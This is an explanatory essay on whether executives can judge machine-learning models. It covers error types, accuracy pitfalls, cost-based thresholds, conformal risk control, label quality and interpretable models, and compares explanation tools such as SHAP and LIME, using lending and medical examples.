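# Can executives judge machine-learning models? Errors, acceptable risk and the skills human oversight requires

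## What executives are asked to judge when they cannot inspect a model

Machine-learning models find patterns in records of past cases and use those patterns to make predictions about new ones. Banks use them to estimate which borrowers will default, insurers use them to set prices, and hospitals use them to pick out the scans that need a doctor's attention first. The people who build a model are rarely the only ones responsible for it. Much of the responsibility falls to executives, meaning senior managers or board members who did not build the model but have to approve, limit or stop it.

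The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for the bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 72% said they held their executive leadership accountable for its uses and outputs. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% reported a partial understanding. Firms were assessing their own understanding as a whole, including that of their data scientists, so an executive who approves a model probably understands it less well than these figures suggest. Executives are seldom the only ones accountable, as 64% of firms also named developers and data science teams, and most listed three or more accountable people or bodies.

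### Why a model resists inspection

A predictive model takes in facts about a case and returns a number. For a loan applicant, the facts might be income, existing debts and missed payments, and the number might be a 12% chance of default. The organisation then turns the number into an action, typically by declining everyone above a cut-off called the decision threshold.

The difficulty is in understanding how a model turns facts about an applicant into a score. An old-fashioned credit scorecard uses a short list of points, adding some for a steady job and subtracting some for each missed payment. A director could read it on one page and dispute each line. Gradient boosting, the most common type of model in the Bank of England's survey, accounts for 32% of reported uses. It builds a long series of small decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. Each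 new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the final score adds up the contributions of all the trees, often hundreds.

Anyone can read a single tree, but the sum of many trees is harder to read because the inputs interact. A high income may lower the predicted risk a lot for someone with a long credit history and hardly at all for someone who opened three accounts last month. Income then has no single effect on the prediction, and its effect in each case depends on thousands of numbers set by a training procedure rather than a person. Large neural networks have millions or billions of such numbers, called parameters. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US banking agencies issued jointly in April 2026, lists complexity among the factors that raise a model's inherent risk.

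Suppliers' secrecy makes models harder to judge. According to the guidance, a bank that buys a model may never receive the code, data or methodology that it would have if its own staff had built it. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the latest edition of the British survey, says that outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms class as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The regulators warn that the two surveys covered different respondents, so the size of the rise is uncertain. In the latest survey, 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them.

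### The factual judgement and the value judgement

An executive who cannot follow a model's workings still has to judge where and how often it is wrong, and how much error is acceptable, of which kind and affecting whom. The first judgement is factual, and more and better data make it more accurate. The second is a value judgement, which data don't settle because it depends on what the organisation owes its customers and how much loss it is prepared to bear.

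The factual judgement requires checking the model's outputs against the ground truth, which is the set of recorded outcomes or labels used to decide whether an output counts as right or wrong. For a loan, the ground truth is whether the borrower repaid. Despite the name, these records can be incomplete or wrong. A lender does not normally learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and the labels on medical images often come from human experts, who make mistakes.

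Against the ground truth, a model that sorts cases into two groups can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a false alarm: the model flags an applicant who would have repaid. A false negative is a miss: the model passes an applicant who goes on to default. ("Positive" means only that the model reported the thing it looks for, however unwelcome.)

Models that output probabilities can also be poorly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities do not match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated model assigns loan applicants a 20% risk of default, about 20 in every 100 of them default. If 40 do, the model may still rank applicants in the right order, but a bank that set its interest rates using the 20% figure will have charged for only half its losses. A model's accuracy can also fall because the world no longer resembles its training data, a problem called drift.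 This may happen to a model trained on data from years of low interest rates once rates rise.

The value judgement is starkest in medicine. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) discuss a system that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. A false positive causes a healthy person some worry and an unnecessary examination, while a false negative may leave a cancer untreated. A developer can give one type of error more weight to reflect this difference, but choosing any weight assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, and some people reject that assumption. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 offers little help, because it requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify a figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that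 the technical standards now being prepared will specify one.

In practice the two judgements affect each other. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses what philosophers of science call inductive risk, which means that anyone who accepts a claim on incomplete evidence risks the consequences if it is false. Its example is a research challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. Someone who wrongly concludes from this that lives are unpredictable may give up on policies that would have helped, and someone who wrongly concludes the opposite may waste public money on algorithms that don't work. How strong the evidence must be depends on which mistake is worse. The claim "This model is good enough to go live" involves the same kind of value judgement, even though it sounds like a report from the data science team.

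### A worked example: 10,000 loan applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 500 of them would default. A model flags 80% of those 500 and mistakenly flags 10% of the other 9,500. The lender declines everyone the model flags.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Model passes | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

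Accuracy, in the technical sense, is the share of predictions that are correct. The model is right about 400 defaulters and 8,550 good customers, so its accuracy is 89.5%. Approving everyone without using a model would be wrong only about the 500 defaulters. That gives an accuracy of 95%, so an executive who saw only accuracy would reject the model.

Judging the model by its accuracy could be an expensive mistake, because accuracy treats a default and a lost good customer as equally bad, which is false for most lenders. With the model, 100 of the 8,650 people who get loans default, or about 1.2%; without it, 5% do. If each default costs the lender £5,000 and each good customer turned away costs £500 in lost profit, the model saves £2 million by preventing 400 defaults and loses £475,000 by turning away 950 good customers. It saves money overall whenever a default costs more than about 2.4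 times as much as a lost customer (950 divided by 400).

The same table shows something the accuracy figure conceals, which is that only 400 of the 1,350 people the model flags, or about 30%, would have defaulted. Data scientists call this percentage the model's precision, and they call the share of defaulters it catches, here 80%, its recall. The other 70% of the people the lender declines would have repaid their loans, and the lender's calculations leave out the harm to them. If most of them live in one district or belong to one ethnic group, accuracy, precision and recall for the whole pool will not show it, so someone has to break the results down by group.

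Accuracy can also barely change while a model misses many more defaults. Suppose a recession doubles the number of would-be defaulters to 1,000, and the model still catches 80% of them and still flags 10% of the other applicants. Missed defaults double from 100 to 200, but accuracy falls only from 89.5% to 89.0%, a drop few executives would question.

In other fields, as in lending, a model that never finds what it is meant to detect scores well on accuracy when that thing is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin-cancer app that claims "99.8% accuracy"; melanoma is so rare that a program which cleared every mole in the population could score about as high. *Machine Learning Experiences* (2025), an account of a software-testing project, reports that the team's model had high accuracy but predicted "good fix" every time. The team caught the problem by looking at precision and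 recall.

One common remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defaulters and the share of good customers that the model classifies correctly. By this measure the loan model scores 85% and approving everyone scores 50%, no better than tossing a coin. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives a more extreme example, a test set with 1% positive cases, where a rule that never predicts a positive scores 99% on accuracy and 50% on balanced accuracy. But balanced accuracy also involves a value judgement. Because the loan example has 19 good customers for every defaulter, the measure gives one missed defaulter the same weight as 19 good customers wrongly declined. That ratio comes from the mix of applicants, and the lender may never have discussed it. An executive who receives a single score therefore also receives a judgement, perhaps an accidental one, about which errors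 matter.

Better figures are often available. In the Bank of England's survey, 88% of the firms using AI said they monitored measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. The survey does not show which of these measures are reported to the board.

### Checking cases and judging models

People can oversee a model at two levels. In case review, a person checks individual outputs and may change them. An override is a human decision that replaces the model's output in a particular case. In model-level oversight, people judge the model as a whole from its aggregate results and decide whether, where and how to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction and illustrates it with a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong reading corrects that patient's report. A governance committee restricts the tool to certain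 groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it has made errors and reports the fault to the vendor.

At a lender, the reviewer is a loan officer who goes through flagged applications. The line manager tracks how often reviewers override the model and reports odd patterns upwards. The executive decides whether the model goes live, for which loans, and when to withdraw it. The board sets the risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of model risk it will accept. Model risk here means the possible harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve observes that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

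Careful review of individual cases cannot make up for poor review of aggregate results, or vice versa. About seven in ten of the 1,350 applications flagged for the loan officer come from people who would repay, so finding a wrong flag is no sign that the model has broken down. The 100 defaulters whom the model passed are not among the flagged applications, so the officer cannot find them by reviewing those applications more carefully. The executive can learn from aggregate results that about 950 of the flags are wrong, but not which ones.

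The executive also depends on someone to collect those results. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. At the rest, executives would probably have little basis for judging an individual model once its approval papers go out of date.

At both levels, people may trust a model too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a model's output even though the model is more accurate than the person.

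There are four main views on whether an executive can make the factual judgement and the value judgement about a model that nobody can read. The first is that measured results suffice, since a person can judge a model by its record of errors without knowing how it works inside. The second is that whoever is accountable must understand how the model reaches its outputs, because a record covers only past conditions. Bank supervisors hold the third view, that the organisation should do the judging through effective challenge, the Federal Reserve's term for critical review by experts with the independence and standing to get a model changed. Sceptics hold the fourth, that oversight is oversold because people cannot reliably do what the rules require. They also share the concern of Gaube and colleagues, who warn that a poorly designed arrangement can give people responsibility for harm without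 the power to prevent it.

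## The view that measured results are enough to judge a model

People rely on many things they can't explain. Most airline passengers don't know how a pilot handles a crosswind, but they trust that an examiner has watched the pilot land in one. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors who had seen aspirin relieve pain prescribed it for nearly a century without understanding how it worked.

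Those who think measured results are enough want executives to judge a model by its results, as doctors judged aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. An executive should ask how often the model errs in each direction and how much damage each kind of error does, and can leave its inner workings to the people who built it. On this view, an explanation of those workings adds nothing the executive needs if the answers are good, and can't make the model acceptable if they are bad.

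### Formulas against experts

The evidence for this view is older than machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each of them, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier test of a formula against expert judgement.

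Paul Meehl, a psychologist, had found about 20 such comparisons by 1954, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. The 1996 review covers 136, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. Grove and Meehl counted one side as better only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy. The formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more. Their training and experience made little difference.

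Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, offers the explanation that people are good at choosing which information to look at but bad at combining it. One of his examples is a study in which doctors scored several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' scores for the separate features did predict survival.

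Even a crude formula can predict better than people do. Dawes took three facts about graduate students at the University of Oregon (test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college) and weighted them equally. The result had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings their teachers later gave them, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though Dawes had comparable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

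This should worry any executive who approves a model because its outputs "look about right", since that kind of judgement repeatedly did worse than formulas. But unlike a modern black box, those formulas were readable. Anyone could have read Burgess's 21 facts and objected to one of them. The studies strongly support comparing predictions with what later happened, which banks do routinely and call outcomes analysis. They can't show that reading the formula is a waste of time, because all the formulas they tested were readable.

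### Machines predict and people price the errors

If a machine makes the predictions, the executive still has to exercise judgement. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines judgement narrowly as working out what each action would be worth in each situation that might arise.

Their simplest example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The decision would be easy if the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent. When it has only a probability of fraud, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Likewise, a doctor can't decide whether to operate on a mass in a patient's liver just from a scan that gives it a 33.3% chance of being malignant.

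Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can work out payoffs, which was a safer assumption in 2019 than it is now. But an executive who also lets a machine choose the payoffs has delegated the value judgement as well as the factual one.

Payoffs can even justify a rule that makes more mistakes. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton imagines a dermatologist and a machine that each classify 90% of moles correctly but get different ones wrong. If the clinic takes a biopsy whenever either suspects cancer, it makes more errors in total, because it acts on both sets of false alarms. The firm still thinks this may be the best rule, because a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. The same rule might be a bad one for mammograms, because a breast biopsy is more painful and expensive than shaving off a mole.

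### From costs to a cut-off

For a lender, the payoffs fix the decision threshold exactly. Suppose a loan that the customer repays earns £600, a default loses £5,400, and declining an applicant earns nothing. Write p for the applicant's probability of default. On average, approving the loan earns (1 − p) × £600 and loses p × £5,400, so the lender should approve as long as

(1 − p) × 600 > p × 5,400.

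Adding 600p to both sides gives 600 > 6,000p, so the lender should approve whenever p is below 10%. In general, the threshold is the gain from a good loan divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a bad one.

Suppose the finance department has left out the cost of chasing debts, and a default really loses the lender £10,800. The threshold should then be 600 ÷ 11,400, or about 5.3%. A lender that keeps it at 10% will still approve people with an 8% risk of default, expecting to make £120 on each on average, but will lose £312. No test of the model will reveal this mistake, because the model's 8% estimate is correct.

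The £5,400 may also be right while the model's probabilities are wrong. If the people it scores at 8% actually default 16% of the time, the lender loses £360 on each, but comparing predictions with outcomes will expose this error. Measured results can correct the model's probabilities but do much less to correct the executive's cost estimates, which may be off by more than a factor of two.

### Turning a tolerance into a setting

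Boards often prefer to set a limit, such as missing no more than 5% of the cases a model should catch, without stating the costs. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for turning such a limit into a model setting. Developers can use the method without understanding how the model works.

The method needs a setting that makes the model more or less cautious, such as a cut-off. It also needs a loss, which is a number for how bad the result is in a single case, and a set of calibration cases with known outcomes that the developers kept out of training. The developers try out settings on the calibration cases and choose the least cautious one that satisfies

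(n × average loss + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ tolerance,

where n is the number of calibration cases and B is the largest loss possible in one case. The formula treats the next, unseen case as if it were going to turn out as badly as it could. If the average stays within the tolerance even then, the setting passes.

With 999 calibration cases, losses between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 5%, the total loss plus 1 must be no more than 5% of 1,000, which is 50. The losses may therefore add up to at most 49, an average of about 4.9%. The limit is stricter for smaller samples, which seems right. With 99 cases, the permitted average falls to about 4.0%. With 19, every loss must be zero. With fewer than 19, no setting can pass the test, so the method uses the most cautious setting available.

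Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed, and the tolerance was 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on 781 others, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the rate exceeded 10% in many of the splits. The method guarantees only that losses will stay within the tolerance on average, not in every deployment, let alone for every patient or group of patients. A board that hears "guaranteed 10%" could easily miss the difference.

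The guarantee also requires, among other conditions, that the new case and the calibration cases be exchangeable, meaning that any order of arrival was equally likely. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) tightens the method but keeps this condition, and it treats the model as fixed. Developers who retrain the model therefore need to calibrate it again.

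The original method also requires that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The number of missed defaulters meets this condition, because declining more applicants can't increase it. The lender's total cost can rise, however, because beyond some point a stricter cut-off loses more in good customers than it saves in defaults. In such cases, the original method can let the loss far exceed the tolerance. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to these losses, with an allowance that depends on how much the chosen setting would move if the developers added or removed one case. For example, developers can apply the extended method to a model that gives no answer when its confidence is low. The tolerance then limits the error rate among the cases the model does answer.

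One of the strongest arguments for judging a model by measured results is that an executive who couldn't describe a decision tree can still decide how much error to tolerate, and an engineer can set the model to meet that limit.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

The comparison with medicine, though, makes most business models look better tested than they are. A good drug trial follows both the patients who got the drug and those who didn't, and patients in the next decade will have much the same bodies as those in the trial. Few lenders have similar evidence about their loans. Neither drug trials nor loan models provide much information about rare disasters.

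Suppose a model gets through 300 independent test cases without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. An executive can therefore rule out failure rates above 1% with roughly 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In general, if a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 cases without a failure.

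This hardly matters when failures cost little. But suppose the model approves an organised fraud costing £5 million once in every 1,000 applications. The average loss would be £5,000 per application, far more than the £600 the lender makes on a good loan. A model with this flaw would still have a 74% chance of getting through a 300-case test without a failure.

### The loans nobody made

The lender in the earlier example of 10,000 applicants will eventually see that 100 of the people it approved have defaulted, but it will never find out that 950 of the 1,350 it declined would have repaid. Debevoise & Plimpton note that nobody can score a refusal as right or wrong.

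So the lender can't calculate the share of defaulters its model catches, or the share of its flags that are correct. If the model had wrongly turned away twice as many good customers, the default rate on approved loans would have been 1.3% instead of 1.2%, and nothing in the repayment records would look wrong. An executive who judges the model by its results sees outcomes only for approved applicants, while all the people it may have treated unfairly are among those it rejected.

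The best reply is a random audit, in which the lender approves some of the flagged applicants anyway and sees who repays. If it approved a random 135 of the 1,350, about 40 would default and 95 would repay, at a net cost of about £159,000. The lender would learn that the true default rate among the people it declines is probably between 23% and 38%.

The lender could also learn something much more cheaply by auditing applicants close to the cut-off. Approving an applicant with a 12% risk costs only £120 on average, and these are the applicants whose decisions would change if the threshold moved. Audits near the cut-off won't find a group of good customers whom the model has mistakenly scored at 60%, so a careful lender would also audit a few high-risk applicants, despite the greater cost. Not every institution can run such audits; a parole board, for instance, could hardly release a random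 sample of the prisoners it considers most dangerous.

### When last year's results stop applying

Results also arrive late. A loan made in January may not default until the following year, and by then the lender may have used the same model to approve thousands more.

Whether this matters depends on what has changed. Suppose more young people apply, but those with a given income and credit history default as often as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the developers can then keep their guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new applicants. A recession is harder to handle because people with the same income and credit history default more often, and reweighting old cases can't show how income and credit history now relate to default.

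Angelopoulos and colleagues can still set an upper limit on the average loss under any kind of change, but the limit rises with the distance between the old conditions and the new ones, and a lender can't measure that distance fully until the new outcomes come in. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method to data that break its original condition, but the lender still has to wait for those outcomes.

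Defenders of measured results would say this is an argument for measuring more often, and they are partly right. A lender can watch for early signs such as missed first payments and decide in advance how many will make it suspend the model. Losses from drift are then a known cost of lending, but the lender still has to survive those that build up before the signs appear.

### When experts wrote the answer key

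So far the outcome has been clear, since the borrower either repaid or didn't. Many models have no such outcome to predict. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 in the radiology department of a large US hospital, watching managers decide whether to adopt AI tools. The 23 managers were doctors or medically trained AI specialists, and most still read scans themselves. The researchers sat in on 31 evaluation meetings, held 22 formal interviews and followed five tools through the process.

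The managers began as this view recommends. They looked at each tool's reported AUC, a standard score that gives the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The developers of the two breast-cancer tools reported higher scores than those of human radiologists. The managers then checked the credentials of the experts who had labelled the data, were satisfied, and ran pilots on the hospital's own cases. All five tools disappointed them. The software outlined one patient's brain tumour along with half the scalp, and a manager who saw the result called the segmentation "atrocious".

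| Tool | Reported score | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Taken further |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one more | Taken further |
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 (a similar score for overlap) | Taken further |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Left unclear |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 0.88 | Left unclear |

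When the managers looked for the cause, they began to doubt the labels. To keep the comparison with the machine fair, the experts who read the mammograms had not seen the patients' earlier images. In ordinary practice, ignoring those images would be malpractice. The managers' own labels were little better. In the pilots they had mostly used the opinions of one or two senior colleagues, and they now realised they didn't know how often those colleagues agreed with one another or would give the same answer on a different day. For bone age, no later test could show whether an opinion was correct.

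Doubtful labels can make a good model look worse than it is and a flawed one look better. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that finds diagnostic errors in 10% to 20% of cases. If 10% of the labels in a test are wrong, a model that is always right will score 90%, and a model that matches the experts, mistakes included, will score 100%. Models have improved a great deal since Lebovitz and colleagues' study, which makes this problem worse, because a larger share of a better model's apparent errors will be mistakes in the labels.

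The managers had no accuracy figure they trusted, so they asked what would happen if each tool was wrong. They took the brain-tumour tool further because they thought their existing way of measuring tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, and a radiologist would still read every one, so the managers could accept false alarms as long as it didn't miss urgent cases. They could find no similar argument for the breast-cancer tools. The reported scores did not decide which tools went ahead. The mammogram tool scored higher than the brain-tumour tool, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

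*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate in medicine, makes a similar distinction. It finds the case against autonomous black-box systems compelling, but not the case against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

This was one department in one hospital, and defenders of measured results can fairly claim it as a success, because the managers discovered the problem by running pilots, which are a form of measurement. The remedy for bad labels is better ones, such as biopsies or long-term follow-up, where the hospital can afford them. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), a later article for managers, advises looking past performance reports to the ground truth behind them. But the people in the hospital who did this were radiologists,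 who knew what a tumour's edge should look like and what a careful colleague would have checked. A finance director with the same table of scores would have had no reason to doubt them.

### Releasing a model by degrees

On this view, an executive who adds a human reviewer for safety should check the reviewer's track record too, because adding a person is not automatically the safe option. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated firms that gave tasks to people, machines or both together, and charged the firms for serious errors. On hard tasks, the combination could be the most profitable choice, but only if people and machines together did better than the average of the two. Otherwise, the combination could do worse than either alone, because the firm paid for both and gained too little in return. Zanardelli chose the costs in the simulation,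 so it doesn't show how often this happens in real firms.

Defenders of measured results have more confidence in starting small. In shadow running, the model scores real cases while staff keep making the decisions. This exposes crude faults, and data that don't match the test set, without putting customers at risk. It does not show what would have happened if staff had accepted the applicants they turned down, or how staff and applicants will behave once the model's scores affect decisions.

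The next step is gradual release, and the 3/n rule helps in planning it. A model that has handled 300 cases without a failure may still fail up to 1% of the time. If the next stage has 3,000 cases, the firm should be ready for as many as 30 failures. If none occur, the bound drops to about 0.1%, and a stage of 30,000 cases could again produce about 30 failures. Growing threefold at each stage instead of tenfold cuts that number to about nine but slows the launch. An executive can decide whether the firm could tolerate nine failures, or 30, without knowing how the model works.

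A lender can write off 30 bad loans, but for some systems an organisation couldn't accept even one failure. Adding more stages won't help with those systems, because every stage relies on the firm being able to tolerate the failures that might occur during it. Before switching such a system on, an executive would need some reason to expect it to work in conditions that nobody has tested.

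## The view that those accountable must understand how the model works

Knowing how a model works can sometimes supply that reason, or show that there isn't one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on some of the images. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to walk to the X-ray room, so the word could help the network predict who was sick, but it would be useless in a hospital with different equipment. Testing on more images from the original hospitals would have made the network look more reliable.

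On this view, executives can't judge whether a model will keep working unless they know why it has worked so far. They also have to justify decisions. Telling a rejected loan applicant that the model is 89.5% accurate doesn't explain why it rejected them, and European law increasingly requires lenders to give that explanation.

An unexplained decision can also hide a simple mistake. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their record (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Neither the prisoner nor the judge can easily tell whether an error changed the score.

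### Models simple enough to read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black-box models and instead use models that people can understand.

One of her examples is a scorecard for the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. An algorithm chose the items and the points, but anyone can add them up. The card gives up to two points for the number of prior arrests, one for arrests under local ordinances and one for being aged 18 to 24 on release. It subtracts one for being 40 or over. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%.

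A 24-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which gives an estimated risk of 73.1%. At 25, the same person would score 1, and the estimate would fall to 50%. It is hard to believe that one birthday lowers anyone's risk by 23 percentage points, and a director can point this out without training in statistics.

Rudin also reports that, on data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a readable model can match a secret one, but a bank can't infer from it whether a readable model can match gradient boosting.

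The additive model is a stronger rival to gradient boosting. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a popular version, the explainable boosting machine. It works like ordinary gradient boosting, except that each tree uses only one input, and the software cycles through the inputs many times. The trees for each input add up to a single curve. The curve for income, for example, shows how income affects the score at every level. To score an applicant, the model adds up one value from each curve. Developers can also include some pairs of inputs, each with its own chart.

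### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. She argues that when past cases are limited, a great many models are often about equally accurate on them, and such a large group probably includes a simple one. She also cites a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Readable models did as well as black boxes on the competition's data.

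Later comparisons partly support her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, did find a gap. The best method's error was on average 8.3% lower than that of LightGBM (a leading form of gradient boosting), 14.4% lower than that of the explainable boosting machine and 30.6% lower than that of a linear model.

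If the best method had an AUC of 0.80 on a yes-or-no task, gaps of that size would put LightGBM at about 0.78, the additive model at 0.77 and the linear model at 0.71. A lender could therefore get most of the improvement over a linear scorecard from a model whose curves a director can look at. But *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) says scorecards based on logistic regression, a linear method, are still standard in regulated retail lending, although a 2015 benchmark found that ensembles, which combine many models, raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05.

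Average results don't show whether a readable model will match a black box for a particular lender. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't predict which would be, so a lender has to build several and compare them. Rudin's proposal that anyone introducing a black box should have to report the accuracy of the readable alternatives is attractive for this reason. She also makes a stronger proposal, to forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

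These benchmarks may also understate the benefits of readable models, because they keep the data fixed. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed false assumptions and faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

A board can put a price on any remaining gap in performance. In the earlier example of 10,000 loan applicants, suppose a readable model caught 78% of defaulters instead of 80% and flagged just as many good customers. The 10 additional defaults would cost the lender £50,000, or about 3% of what the original model saves. Many boards would probably pay that for a model they could read. But the weaker performance may mainly affect certain customers. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, argue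 that complex models can be better at recognising good borrowers among young people and recent migrants, who have short credit histories.

### How the common explanation tools work

Many organisations keep a black-box model and add a tool to explain it. Most of these tools are feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a model's output. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested four popular tools: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance.

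SHAP uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. Suppose a model uses only income and credit history, and its average prediction is a 12% risk of default. For one applicant it predicts 4%, so SHAP has 8 percentage points to divide between the two inputs. The software reveals them one at a time:

| Order | After the first input | After both | Income's share | History's share |
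|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 9% | 4% | 3 points | 5 points |
| History first | 10% | 4% | 6 points | 2 points |
| Average | | | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |

With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so the software uses samples or mathematical shortcuts.

An executive would normally see only the result. Bauer and colleagues imagine an applicant, Alice, who scores 720 when the average is 650. SHAP attributes 30 of the 70 extra points to her high income, 25 to having no late payments, 20 to her low debts relative to income and 10 to her long credit history. It subtracts 10 for a recently opened account and 5 for using a lot of her available credit. The figures are only a comparison with other people, so they don't mean that a higher income would raise Alice's score further.

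The answer therefore depends on which people the applicant is compared with. To "hide" an input, the software fills in values from a comparison group, called the background data. Suppose a scorecard takes off one point for each percentage point of available credit in use and 40 for each missed payment. An applicant is using 70% of her credit and has missed one payment. Compared with the average applicant, who uses 40% and has missed half a payment, she loses 30 points for credit use and 20 for missed payments. Compared with approved applicants, who use 35% on average and have missed none, she loses 35 and 40. The main reason for her rejection changes from credit use to missed payments, even though her record and the model are the same. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) discusses the same effect in the reasons banks give for declining loans. Bauer and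 colleagues warn that a lender could deliberately choose background data that make a sensitive input such as gender look unimportant.

LIME also explains one prediction at a time. It generates fictional applicants who closely resemble the real one, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. For people like this applicant, the formula might add half a percentage point of risk for each extra £1,000 of debt. Someone has to decide how closely the fictional applicants must resemble the real one, and a different choice may produce a different formula.

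The other two tools describe the model as a whole. For a partial dependence plot, the software sets everyone's income to £20,000 and averages the predictions. It repeats this at £30,000, £40,000 and so on, then plots the averages as a curve. The average can mislead, because the curve may be flat even if a larger loan raises the predicted risk for half the applicants and lowers it for the rest. Permutation importance shows how much the model relies on an input. The software shuffles the income column so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, then measures how much accuracy falls.

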